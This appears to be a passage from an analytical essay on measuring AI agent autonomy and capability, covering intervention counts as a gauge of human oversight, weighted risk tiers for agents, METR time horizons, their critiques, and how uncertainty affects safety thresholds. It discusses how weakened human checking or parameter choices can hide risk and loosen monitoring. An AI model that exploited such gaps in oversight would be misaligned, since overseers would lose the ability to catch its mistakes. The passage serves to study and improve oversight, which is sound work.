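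Kolluri and colleagues exclude failed tasks from the load because a real user would probably reject some of the agent's actions and give up. For completed tasks, they assume the person approves every request. Their measures therefore show how often an agent would need a person, but not how carefully that person would check its requests.

The size of an intervention matters too. Suppose an email lists ten jobs for the agent. The user could approve each action, or confirm once that the email is trustworthy and let the agent do all ten, which reduces the number of interventions from ten to one. If the user reads the email closely, one confirmation may be better oversight than ten hurried clicks, but the count would be the same if they hadn't read it.

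### A better agent or a less attentive person

The fall from 5.4 interventions to 3.3 could mean that Claude Code made fewer mistakes or that Anthropic's staff caught fewer of them. Suppose, to keep things simple, that each intervention corrects one mistake and that staff caught 90% of mistakes in August. The other numbers below are also invented, apart from the interventions:

| Per session | August | December, if the agent improved | December, if attention fell |
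|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes | 6.0 | 3.7 | 6.0 |
| Share caught | 90% | 90% | 55% |
| Interventions | 5.4 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Mistakes missed | 0.6 | 0.4 | 2.7 |

The same intervention count is consistent with missed mistakes falling by over a third or rising to four and a half times their earlier number. If they had risen, a company that extended the agent's permissions because of the count alone would be making a serious error.

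The success rate on Anthropic staff's most difficult tasks doubled over the same months, which is some evidence that the agent improved and makes inattention less likely to be the whole explanation. But Anthropic used Claude to judge success, and the success rate covers only the most difficult tasks, while the intervention figure is an average over sessions. Staff could have supervised difficult work closely and paid less attention to the rest.

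Experienced users in the public data interrupt more often than new ones, which Anthropic interprets as a sign of active monitoring. But many interruptions have little to do with catching mistakes. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% were to add technical context or corrections, 17% were because Claude was slow, hanging or excessive, and 7% were because people already had enough help. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more input.

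Intervention counts can fall for other reasons. Claude Code's auto mode, for instance, replaces many human approvals with automatic ones. The programmer Simon Willison thinks this is better than constant requests because people get tired of confirming and click "OK" without much thought. If so, some of the approvals that auto mode removes provided little oversight. People can also misjudge when they need to intervene. Lassiter and Bent describe a study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misunderstood when they had to take over.

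A company has to estimate the share of mistakes that people catch to tell a better agent from a less attentive person. It could plant harmless faulty actions in a sandbox and count how many its staff stop. If they stopped 36 out of 40 in August and 22 out of 40 in December, the catch rates would be 90% and 55%, with 95% confidence intervals of about 77–96% and 40–69%. The intervals don't overlap, so a test this small would be enough to detect a drop that large. Staff who expect planted mistakes may be unusually alert, so the company should also have a second person review a random sample of ordinary sessions for mistakes that nobody caught. Comparing similar tasks in both months would rule out the possibility that the work had become easier.

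Later outcomes can also help show whether people intervene less because the agent has improved or because they have stopped checking its work. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* combines Claude Code usage records with productivity measures from GitHub. Productivity alone would not distinguish the two, because a team that stops checking also works faster, at least for a while. A company could use the same kind of combined data to track how often it reverses or repairs changes that the agent made without intervention. If that rate stays level while interventions fall, the agent has probably improved.

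### What the weights do

Some researchers combine several measures into a composite score. Trumpler and colleagues count the share of tasks that an agent generates itself (the initiative rate) and the share on which it consults someone (the consultation rate). Their formula is

autonomy score = w₁ × initiative rate + w₂ × (1 − consultation rate)

where the two weights add up to 1. An agent that generates 90% of its tasks and consults on 80% of them scores 0.69 if w₁ is 0.7, but 0.41 if w₁ is 0.3. Trumpler and colleagues leave the weights to whoever uses the score, and do not state which ones produced the average of 0.83 in their own simulations.

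A weight can also decide how much testing an agent receives. Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose a risk score for agents in financial institutions:

R = α × (I × A) + (1 − α) × T

I is the harm an agent could cause, from 1 to 10. A is its autonomy, from 1 (a person approves every action) to 5 (nobody reviews individual actions). T reflects the number and power of its tools, up to 20. With α set at 0.6, the maximum score is 38. Agents that score at least 75% of the maximum go in Tier 1, those between 40% and 75% go in Tier 2, and the rest go in Tier 3.

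One of the 17 agents in their simulated bank reports on capital and has I = 10, A = 4 and T = 12.5. Its score is 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 12.5 = 29.0, just above the Tier 1 cut-off of 28.5. Lowering α from 0.6 to 0.4 changes the score to 23.5 and the cut-off to 24.0, so the agent drops to Tier 2. The bank would then need 200 samples of its reasoning instead of 500 as a baseline for monitoring, although neither the agent nor its supervision had changed. With α still at 0.6, the bank could get the same reduction by having a person review the agent's logs every day, which would lower A to 3 and the score to 23.0.

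Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj give tools a low weight so that a long list of harmless tools doesn't make an agent look dangerous. Their example is a document indexer with 60 read-only tools. At α = 0.4, the indexer would land exactly on the Tier 2 cut-off and join the capital reporter there, which is clearly wrong. But their reason for a low weight doesn't determine the exact value. At α = 0.45, the indexer stays in Tier 3, as they intend, and the capital reporter still falls to Tier 2, with a score of 24.9 against a cut-off of 25.1. An auditor who sees only the tier can't tell whether it resulted from the agent's autonomy, its tools or the choice of α.

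## The case that a single number misleads

Sceptics think a time horizon leaves out as much information as a risk tier does. "12 hours" doesn't show which tasks METR used, whom it timed or how often the model failed. METR's researchers accept much of this criticism. In January, METR (2026) published a list of limitations by one of the time-horizon paper's main authors, who believes many people overstate the precision of the figures and draw conclusions the evidence doesn't fully support.

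### Tidy tasks and a small group of people

In *Against the METR graph* (2026), Witkin argues that the chart reveals almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. His first objection is that the tasks are unrealistic. Software scores them, and the agent rarely has to save resources or deal with anyone else. A single mistake seldom ruins the work, and little in the environment changes unless the agent changes it. In practice, an engineer fixing the invoice bug might have to ask the accounts team which date the law requires while a colleague edits the same file, and a wrong fix could go out to thousands of customers.

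METR's researchers scored their tasks on 16 such "messiness" factors. No model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, and Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result. METR agrees that its tasks are less messy than most paid work and that agents do worse on messy tasks. The 30% figure is out of date because it covers models from early 2025 and before, but the gap between messier and less messy tasks may remain.

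The researchers found fairly consistent results across levels of messiness, which is some reason to think the trend isn't limited to the tidiest tasks. But even the messier half of the tasks was tidy. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* (2025), the longer tasks averaged 3.2 out of 16 for messiness and none scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

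METR's November 2026 update tested models on some messier work. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results support Witkin's first objection, as does Naam's comparison with companies' internal records in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026).

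Witkin's more serious objection is to the human completion times. For the main group of 97 tasks, METR had 286 successful attempts, or about three per task, mostly by people it found through its employees' professional networks. It paid them by the hour, which Witkin thinks encouraged them to work slowly. It also paid a bonus of half the hourly rate times the average time to anyone who succeeded, and a bonus of the full rate times the average time to whoever was fastest. If the rate is $80 and the average time is four hours, someone who succeeds in five hours earns $560, and someone who succeeds in three without being the fastest earns $400. The slower person earns more in total but less per hour ($112 against $133), so whether the pay encouraged slow work depends on whether people had other paid work to go to.

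The stronger evidence that the times are too long is that METR's own engineers, who already knew its code, fixed issues in it 5 to 18 times faster than the people METR had hired. If that ratio held for longer tasks, a 12-hour horizon would correspond to between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours of work by someone who knew the code. METR accepts that its times are probably too long for an expert in their usual job. Its comparison with a new hire suits a company deciding whether to hire a freelancer, but not one that wants to replace its maintainers. However, METR also leaves out failed attempts, which makes its times too short. ErnestScribbler found that including them raises horizons by 28–47%.

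Many people reply to Witkin that only the trend matters, because an error that multiplies every human time by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged. He responds that the errors probably vary with task length. Experts may save little time on a two-minute task and much more on a long one, so better baselines would narrow the range of human times and make growth look slower.

Suppose the human times are right for one-minute tasks but ten times too long for tasks listed at 167 hours, with the error growing steadily in between on a logarithmic scale. Each apparent doubling would then be a real increase of only 68%, and a doubling time of seven months would become about nine. Even an error this large would only push back a forecast's dates. METR concedes in its list that if its estimated times for the longer tasks are systematically wrong, it could also be misjudging how much progress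 sped up in 2025.

Witkin also suspects that models have seen some of the answers. Of the 35 task families he could identify, 11 had public solutions. In a later analysis of the expanded suite, METR (2026) found that removing the public tasks, about 15% of the total, changed most 50% horizons by only 5–10%. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell from about 12 hours to 7. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks, and METR suspects the drop reflects how much a few tasks can change the result.

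### Success half the time

When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, many people on social media reacted with alarm. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thought they had overlooked the success rate. His *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (2026) argues that reliability is the central problem with generative AI and that a chart based on 50% success does not address it at all. Commentators worried that Mythos had "broken" the chart by solving nearly all its tasks, but Marcus points out that the chart would have plenty of room left if METR required 80% or 95% success.

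In its list, METR agrees that some tasks are worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time. These are tasks where reliability is critical and the results are hard to check.

METR has too few tasks to measure a 99% horizon. It estimates that this would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, more than its whole suite contained. An agent that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 300 tasks in a row (0.99^300), so even a perfect record on a smaller set would be weak evidence of 99% reliability.

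METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons have done so. This is weaker support than it appears, because both horizons come from the same two-parameter curve and so are not fully independent estimates. If a model gets better at very long tasks, the fitted curve can flatten and its 80% horizon can fall, even though the model is no worse at any task. Marcus is therefore right that the chart can't establish how reliability will develop.

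He also objects to extending the trend indefinitely, comparing it to assuming that a baby who doubles in weight in four months will keep doubling until college. METR answers that an exponential curve fits the results for models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line, and that it has seen no sign of a slowdown. That fit doesn't guarantee anything about the next decade, but a developer planning safeguards for next year needs the trend to hold for only a few more doublings. METR reported in its November update that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

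### Why "twice as capable" has no fixed meaning

*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) raises a problem that would remain even if METR had perfect tasks and thousands of human completion times. The objection depends on the difference between ordinal, interval and ratio scales. An ordinal scale gives only an order, as finishing places in a race show who beat whom but not by how much. An interval scale also has equal steps, so going from 10°C to 20°C is the same increase as going from 20°C to 30°C. But 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, because 0°C is only the freezing point of water. Saying that one value is twice another requires a ratio scale, which has a true zero.

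Lewis gives the example of two people who score 6 and 4 out of 10 on a maths test. The first is probably better at maths, but it would be absurd to call them 50% better. Similarly, he thinks measures of AI can usually rank models but can't show how much more capable one is than another.

A model with a ten-hour horizon isn't necessarily twice as capable as one with a five-hour horizon, even though a ten-hour task is twice as long. Lewis points out that if capability were proportional to horizon, the update from Claude Opus 4.5 (293 minutes) to Opus 4.6 (719 minutes) would be a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5, because it added 426 minutes. Counting doublings gives a more plausible picture, in which the update was worth 1.3 doublings, compared with 6.2 between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5. But the data don't show that doublings are the right unit either.

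Lewis suggests that the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty. He could answer a question from the 12-times table instantly, but would need weeks with textbooks to answer one from a doctoral exam. If he is right, exponential growth in the horizon could reflect steady improvement in the model. The share of METR's tasks that models complete has risen in roughly straight lines, and each gain of six percentage points corresponds to about one doubling of the horizon.

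Part of the apparent acceleration in 2024 might also come from the test. Around then, the best models moved from METR's single-step tasks to its longer ones, and longer tasks may magnify small improvements. For example, if an agent's success rate on each step rises from 98% to 99%, its success rate on a task of 50 independent steps rises from 36% to 61%. Lewis doesn't claim to have proved this explanation.

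METR can accept most of this argument and still use its score. A developer with an 80-hour threshold needs to know whether a model is above it and how quickly horizons are growing in hours, not whether one model is twice as capable as another. The objection is a bigger problem for METR's 2024 aim of an evenly spaced score. A safety buffer of "two doublings" may be a much larger gap at some points on the scale than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

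### Common misreadings and how to prevent them

METR's horizon is based on how long tasks take a human expert, but people often take it to be the time an AI system can run by itself. Agents are typically several times faster than the expert on the tasks they complete. A New York Times article, reprinted by The Indian Express in April 2026, introduced METR's chart with the question of how long agents "could work before getting stuck", though it went on to explain the measure correctly.

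Companies add to the confusion by also advertising running times. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (Rodriguez, 2026) repeats Anthropic's claim that by late 2025 Claude could work alone for more than 30 hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, released around then, was under five hours. The two figures don't conflict, because Anthropic's is how long the model ran and METR's is how long the work would take a person. A report should give the unit as "hours of human work" and list the agent's running time separately if anyone measured it.

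Another misreading is to apply the software horizon to all work. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis describe social media posts that did this when the chart first appeared in 2025. Second Thoughts found that many people took the study as confirmation that AI would be able to replace most workers within five years. METR's researchers found similar horizons for maths, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight. At that ratio, a model with a five-hour software horizon would have a horizon of only three to eight minutes for such work. The ratio may have changed since, but it shows why a report should name the kind of work in the same sentence as the figure and say which other kinds nobody tested.

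A model can also fail every attempt at some tasks shorter than its horizon, though descriptions of the metric can suggest otherwise. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the figure as based on "the longest task that the model can complete", and the New York Times article referred to tasks that agents complete "reliably". Success depends on the kind of task as well as its length. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running models. A report should give the 80% horizon beside the 50% one, along with success rates for the main kinds of task.

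Finally, people treat the central estimate as the finding. The New York Times article describes OpenAI and Anthropic as fighting to outdo each other's scores, and *How to game the METR plot* warns against using the chart to judge individual models or compare American and Chinese progress. In 2025 the leading models differed mainly on tasks of one to four hours, and METR had only 14 tasks of that length.

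METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR's list says that its author has no idea whether the true value is 3.5 hours or 6.5, and that there is little sense in caring whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. It defends the long-run growth rate as the main result. A report should therefore round the estimate, show the interval just as prominently, and state how many tasks were about as long as the horizon.

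For Claude Opus 4.6, a caption that prevents all these misreadings might be:

METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeds half the time on self-contained tasks, mostly in software, that would take a skilled newcomer about 12 hours (95% confidence interval: 5 to 66 hours). For an 80% success rate, the estimate is a little over one hour. These are hours of human work, and the agent usually needs less time. It may still fail at much shorter tasks, and this test does not cover other kinds of work.

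This is too long for a headline, but someone who has to approve a release can read four sentences.

### Expert judgement as an alternative

Witkin would abandon the chart and look for better information, but he doesn't say what should replace it. Lewis would break a broad question into narrower ones and consider several kinds of evidence for each. To judge whether AI is a major cybersecurity risk, for instance, he would look at incidents, insurance premiums, newly discovered software vulnerabilities, test results and testimony from people in the field. None of these settles the question, and experts would have to decide how much weight to give each.

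Much of the relevant evidence about a developer's own models is inside the company. According to METR's list, converting a horizon into a gain in research speed requires records of how long people spend giving instructions, waiting, checking results and writing code themselves. Suppose a new model needs five interventions per task where the old one needed ten, but its mistakes are subtler and take 12 minutes each to fix instead of 6. Staff still spend an hour on each task. A higher test score would not show this, but an assessor who could interview staff and examine their records might notice it.

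However, outsiders can't check a judgement the way they can check a score. In METR's recent investigation at Anthropic, the company redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR admitted that the public would have to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Access to the evidence would not remove every doubt. METR's summary, which appears in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* (2026), acknowledges that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

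Experts who work closely together can also disagree widely. When the New York Times asked METR's researchers how likely AI was to begin improving itself explosively in 2026, their answers ranged from less than 1% to around 10%. A developer that accepts a 1% risk would reach opposite decisions depending on which researcher it asked.

METR's scores are easier to dispute because it publishes its analysis code and raw data, which let Witkin trace the task families and ErnestScribbler recalculate the horizons. But most of the tasks are private, so outsiders can't repeat the whole test. Making a test more realistic can also make it harder to check. Automatic scoring lets a second team get the same result from the same attempt, but it restricts METR to the tidy tasks that Witkin criticises. When METR asked models to design evaluations, the task was closer to real research, but the result depended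 on what METR's staff considered useful.

Assessors could make their judgements easier to check by publishing, before they get access, which findings would lead them to which conclusion. A second team could then judge the same evidence independently. Outsiders still couldn't see the redacted evidence, but they could see whether the assessors had kept to their criteria and whether the two teams agreed.

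## Whether a score is precise enough to place a model above or below a threshold

A promise to act at a threshold only works if someone can tell which side of it a model is on. Claude Opus 4.6 is a good test case because METR has published a detailed account of what could move its score. The central estimate is 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is about 13 times the bottom, a difference of 3.7 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at the reported rate of 3.6 months per doubling.

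A developer with a 24-hour threshold cannot tell from this range whether the best models had already passed it when Opus 4.6 came out. If the true horizon is 66 hours, they probably passed it about five months before that release. If the true horizon is 5 hours, they would reach it about eight months afterwards.

### Why the interval is so wide

METR calculates the interval by resampling. Its tasks fall into about 80 families of similar tasks. A program draws families at random, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, then does the same with the tasks in each family and the attempts at each task. It fits a new curve to each resampled set, and the spread of the resulting horizons gives the interval. The interval shows roughly how much the score might have changed if METR had written a different set of similar tasks. In a March 2026 note on its modelling assumptions, METR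 calls the choice of tasks the main source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.6 is more than five times the central estimate because the task set is saturated. On an ordinary test, saturation squeezes scores together near the maximum. Lee's example is MMLU, a multi-subject exam for language models on which the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93% since 2024, partly because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. A time horizon has no maximum, so saturation widens the interval instead. Opus 4.6 failed few of the long tasks, so if a resampled set omits some of those failures, the fitted curve stays high well beyond the longest task.

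Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimate for Opus 4.6 to something like 8 or 20 hours.

METR advised developers whose interval includes the threshold to run the tasks again or treat the model as above the threshold. Running the same tasks again would help little, because it reduces only the noise between attempts, and most of the uncertainty comes from which tasks are in the suite.

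### Choices that move the central estimate

The interval leaves out several choices that METR made in its analysis. The March note tries alternatives, and the results for Opus 4.6 differ a good deal:

| Analysis | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's published fit | 11 h 59 min |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as successes | about 9 h |
| One slope shared by all models | about 8 h 20 min |
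| Adjusted for noise in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min |

(The shared-slope value is worked back from the noise-adjusted one.)

In March, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted its curves. It had penalised steep curves, a technique called regularisation, so strongly that every curve was too shallow. This matters for a strong model because METR has many short tasks and few long ones, so the short tasks fix one end of the curve and the slope determines where it crosses 50%. If a model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, its 50% horizon is about 10 hours with a slope of 0.6 (4^(1/0.6)) and 16 hours with a slope of 0.5. Removing the penalty lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Becker gave Lee a central figure of about 14 and a half hours for Opus 4.6, which seems to be the uncorrected value.

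The slope of METR's fitted curve depends heavily on careless mistakes. The curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, and the fitting method heavily penalises confident predictions that turn out wrong. A failure that was given a 10% chance adds 2.3 points to the penalty, while one given a 0.1% chance adds 6.9. Failures on short tasks therefore flatten the curve and raise the 50% horizon, so a model could drop below a threshold set on that measure by getting better at easy tasks. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to over 2 hours.

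A few long tasks can also make the estimated horizon too low. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, yet its 50% horizon was 59 minutes. The model solved none of the tasks lasting two to four hours, and those failures pulled the curve down.

METR tested about ten other ways of fitting the curve. For Opus 4.6, the results varied by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and 2 for the 80% horizon. To see which method predicted best, METR left out one family of tasks at a time, refitted the curve and checked it against the omitted results. The most accurate method gave every model the same slope, which METR's published method does not do.

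The estimate falls to 7 hours 11 minutes on private tasks mostly because they exclude RE-Bench, a set of five public tasks in AI research engineering. Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5 on four of them, including one where the success rate rose from 0% to 100%. METR thinks the scores are legitimate, because Opus 4.6 also does well on other optimisation tasks. But a 12-hour horizon that depends this much on a handful of similar tasks is a poor guide to other kinds of work.

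METR is least sure about the noise in its measures of how long tasks take humans. It estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of the lengths it had to estimate fall within a factor of four. These errors inflate the horizons of the strongest models, because the tasks listed as longest are disproportionately those whose times came out too high. METR tried to correct for this by adding more noise, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating backwards to no noise. This suggested lowering Opus 4.6's horizon by 25–40%, although METR warns against relying on the exact numbers. A cruder check, which counted every task over eight hours as an eight-hour task, lowered recent models' horizons by only 10–15%.

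All these results fall inside the original interval, and every value in the table is below 24 hours. But if the threshold were 10 hours, the choice of method alone would determine whether the model was above or below it. A developer should therefore specify the method along with the threshold, before it has a model to test.

### Where longer tasks are hardly harder

In October 2026, the statisticians Drew Nguyen and Fithian questioned whether every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount, as METR's curve and its simplest alternatives assume. They used METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how hard each task was for the models, and fitted a flexible curve relating that difficulty to human time. The curve rises almost in a straight line for most task lengths but is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person 25 minutes is hardly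 more difficult for a model than one that takes 3. Their estimates also predicted held-out results better than METR's did.

In the flat range, a small change in ability produces a large change in horizon. Suppose each doubling of human time adds one unit of difficulty, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it adds only 0.2. A gain of about 0.8 units would then raise a model's horizon from 2 minutes to 30, but the same gain starting from 30 minutes would raise it only to about 52. Small errors in measuring ability are magnified in the same way, so a threshold in this range, such as ten minutes, would be among the hardest to place a model above or below.

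A 24-hour threshold avoids that range, but long tasks are scarce. It also depends more on expert estimates, because 29% of the tasks in the suite have no usable human timings.

### Why the growth rate is firmer

Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend. METR estimates each model's horizon without using its release date, so the method doesn't force the estimates to rise steadily over time.

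An error that multiplies every human time by the same factor also doesn't affect the trend, because it cancels out of the ratio between two horizons. But the error remains when a developer compares one horizon with a threshold.

METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known. In November 2026, ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in these times, and the confidence intervals for the horizons widened by only 14%. An error shared across all the tasks matters more. The factor of 2.3 that changed doubling times by less than 10% would put Opus 4.6's horizon anywhere between 5.2 and 27.6 hours. That range includes the 24-hour threshold, even before allowing for uncertainty about the choice of tasks.

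METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, a bias that could still change the doubling time and that ErnestScribbler had no data to test. If so, the recorded times for those tasks are shorter than an average professional would need, and horizons have grown faster than the chart suggests. This would counteract the error Witkin suspects, in which the times for long tasks are too long and growth looks too fast.

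The trend is a less reliable guide to the distant future. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four growth curves to METR's data and finds that all four fit past results about equally well but give very different forecasts. Recent changes in the growth rate are uncertain too. Opus 4.6 had double the horizon of GPT-5.2, which was two months older. Lee concludes that nobody can tell whether this was real acceleration or a statistical artefact.

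### Three rules for a 24-hour threshold

Imagine that a developer has promised to install a safeguard before it releases any model with a 50% horizon of 24 hours or more. The threshold is invented, but the scores are METR's for Opus 4.6. The verdict depends on how the developer treats the uncertainty:

| Rule | Comparison | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Use the central estimate | 11 h 59 min against 24 h | Release without the safeguard |
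| Use the upper bound | 66 h against 24 h | Install the safeguard first |
| Central estimate, with a safety margin of two | 11 h 59 min against 12 h | Release without the safeguard, by one minute |
| Central estimate, with a safety margin of three | 11 h 59 min against 8 h | Install the safeguard first |

The central estimate is below the threshold, but the case is close. On METR's published curve, a model with this horizon would succeed on about 40% of 24-hour tasks. If a 50% success rate is dangerous enough to require a safeguard, it is hard to see why a 40% rate would require none.

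Using the upper bound is more cautious, but it would not have stopped every model. Claude Opus 4.5 would have passed, because METR's upper bound for it was 20 hours 25 minutes. As the suite saturates, however, the upper bound depends more on the shortage of long tasks than on the model. Eventually the rule would flag every new model and give the developer no information.

A safety margin moves the threshold to a lower number, but the score still has to be precise enough to place a model above or below it. With a margin of two, the developer would have installed the safeguard based on the figure of 14 and a half hours, then dropped the requirement after METR's correction. A margin does have an advantage, because the developer can set it in advance and say what it is for, such as better prompting by users or the next round of training.

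It should also allow for the time the evaluation takes. METR says a time-horizon evaluation needs at least one to two weeks. Before the release of Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, METR (2026) had 10 business days of access for a preliminary evaluation based on five tasks, which it did not intend as a check against any particular threshold. A fuller evaluation with outside review might take six weeks. If the best horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it would grow by about 30% in that time. A developer whose model scored 18.5 hours might have a successor with a 24-hour horizon by the time the report arrived. The correction for this delay is small compared with an interval whose upper end is 13 times its lower end, and more long tasks would improve the decision more than a faster test.

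The choice between the rules should depend on how much harm each error would do. If the developer follows the central estimate and the true horizon is 66 hours, it releases a model that is 1.5 doublings past the threshold without the safeguard, and it can't undo this if it has published the weights. If it follows the upper bound and the true horizon is 5 hours, it delays a harmless model, perhaps while a competitor releases one. The money it spends on the safeguard may not be wasted, because if the trend continues, its models will need the safeguard about eight months later anyway. This applies to lasting safeguards, such as better protection against theft of the weights, but not to a ban on release, because the developer can't recover the lost sales.

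A simple calculation combines the two costs. Let p be the probability that the model is over the threshold, M the cost of missing a danger and F the cost of a false alarm. The developer should install the safeguard if

p × M > (1 − p) × F

A confidence interval can serve as a rough guide to the probabilities for the true value, although strictly it does not give them. If there is an even chance that the true horizon is above 12 hours, and the upper half of the interval follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, then p is about 21%. The safeguard is then worthwhile if missing a danger costs more than 3.7 times as much as a false alarm. For example, if a false alarm causes a needless delay costing $100 million, the safeguard breaks even when a missed danger would cost $370 million.

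With the noise-adjusted estimate of 7 hours 38 minutes and the same relative spread, p falls to about 9% and the break-even point rises to nearly $1 billion. A developer that expects a missed danger to cost tens of billions of dollars should install the safeguard under either estimate, so it doesn't need a more precise score. One that expects a loss of $500 million should install it under the unadjusted estimate but not under the adjusted one, and METR considers the adjustment very uncertain.

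### What longer tasks would cost

The obvious way to narrow the interval is to add longer tasks, ideally of 40, 80 and 160 hours, as Lee suggests. METR pays people at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. METR typically has about four people attempt each task. With 20 new tasks at each of the three lengths, the timings would cost at least $1.1 million, not counting the cost of writing and checking the tasks. Some attempts would also fail and, under METR's method, give no completion time.

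A large AI company could easily afford this, but finding the people may be harder. A 160-hour task takes four full working weeks, and Lee expects that many experienced programmers would have to leave their jobs to attempt one. The new tasks also might not stay useful for long, because extending the longest task from 30 hours to 160 adds 2.4 doublings, which is less than nine months of progress at the reported rate.

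METR's update of November 2026 adds much longer tasks, but with estimated human times, according to Newsroom America. Estimates are quicker and cheaper than timings, but much less accurate. On METR's own figures for noise, averaging four successful timings would bring about 80% of tasks within a factor of 1.7 of their true length, compared with a factor of four for estimates. A task estimated at 160 hours could plausibly take 40 hours or 640. Kinniment and colleagues acknowledge in the update's title that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

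A company that had promised to act on the upper bound would have a reason to pay for proper timings, because a narrower interval could clear a model that was really below the threshold. A company that acts on the central estimate has no such direct incentive, because a better test could just as easily move its next model above the threshold as below it.

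## Whether test scores match performance in real work

Longer tasks would make a time horizon more precise, but a precise score can still be a poor guide to ordinary work. Until recently, people had to argue about this mostly from the design of the tests. In 2026, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published figures on how often agents succeed at jobs inside their own companies.

### What OpenAI and Google measured

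In September, OpenAI reported how often its coding agents had succeeded at a sample of tasks from everyday use between January and July. The tasks came from people in its research organisation, including those who build infrastructure or manage projects. OpenAI grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would take. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out the tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

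If the classifier finds 35 successes, 35 failures and 30 uncertain cases, leaving out the uncertain ones gives a published success rate of 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 35% to 65%. Excluding jobs with no clear outcome, as METR's tests also do, probably makes OpenAI's sample tidier than its researchers' work as a whole.

The September figures counted a task as a success even if a person had helped. Over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group involved at least one intervention. The November update counted only tasks that agents completed without intervention, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) notes that OpenAI had also updated its methodology. Nobody should therefore join the two sets of figures into one trend. The November update has its own comparison over time:

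| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The first two rows are OpenAI's figures. I calculated the last two by applying METR's formula to the midpoints of the two groups. These estimates are rough, especially the 80% horizons, which are far shorter than the shortest tasks in the table. They suggest that agents became much better at long jobs but still often failed at short ones. By this estimate, the 50% horizon doubled in about five months, a little slower than METR's trend, while the 80% horizon hardly changed.

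The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that stronger models and researchers' better choices about what to delegate could both explain the improvement. Suppose researchers had split their requests evenly between monitoring training runs (79% success) and writing the code that runs finished models (25%), then switched to four monitoring requests for every coding request. The overall success rate would rise from 52% to 68% without any improvement in the agents.

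From August to October, the success rate for launching training runs was 35%. For broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

Google DeepMind released a similar chart with its Gemini 4 Argon model. Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, calls it very similar to OpenAI's but says it covers only one period, so it can't show a trend. He doesn't say whether Google sampled tasks, estimated their length and judged success in the same way as OpenAI, so a difference of a few minutes between the companies is weak evidence about whose agents are better.

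### Naam's comparison with benchmark scores

Naam, a technology writer, used both companies' data to ask how long a task can be before agents' success rate falls below 80%. He then compared the answers with time horizons estimated from benchmark scores:

| | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Task length at 80% success | about 9 minutes | 16 minutes, after Naam's adjustment |
| Gap calculated by Naam | 41 times | 33 times |
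| Benchmark-based estimate implied by the gap | about 6 hours | about 9 hours |

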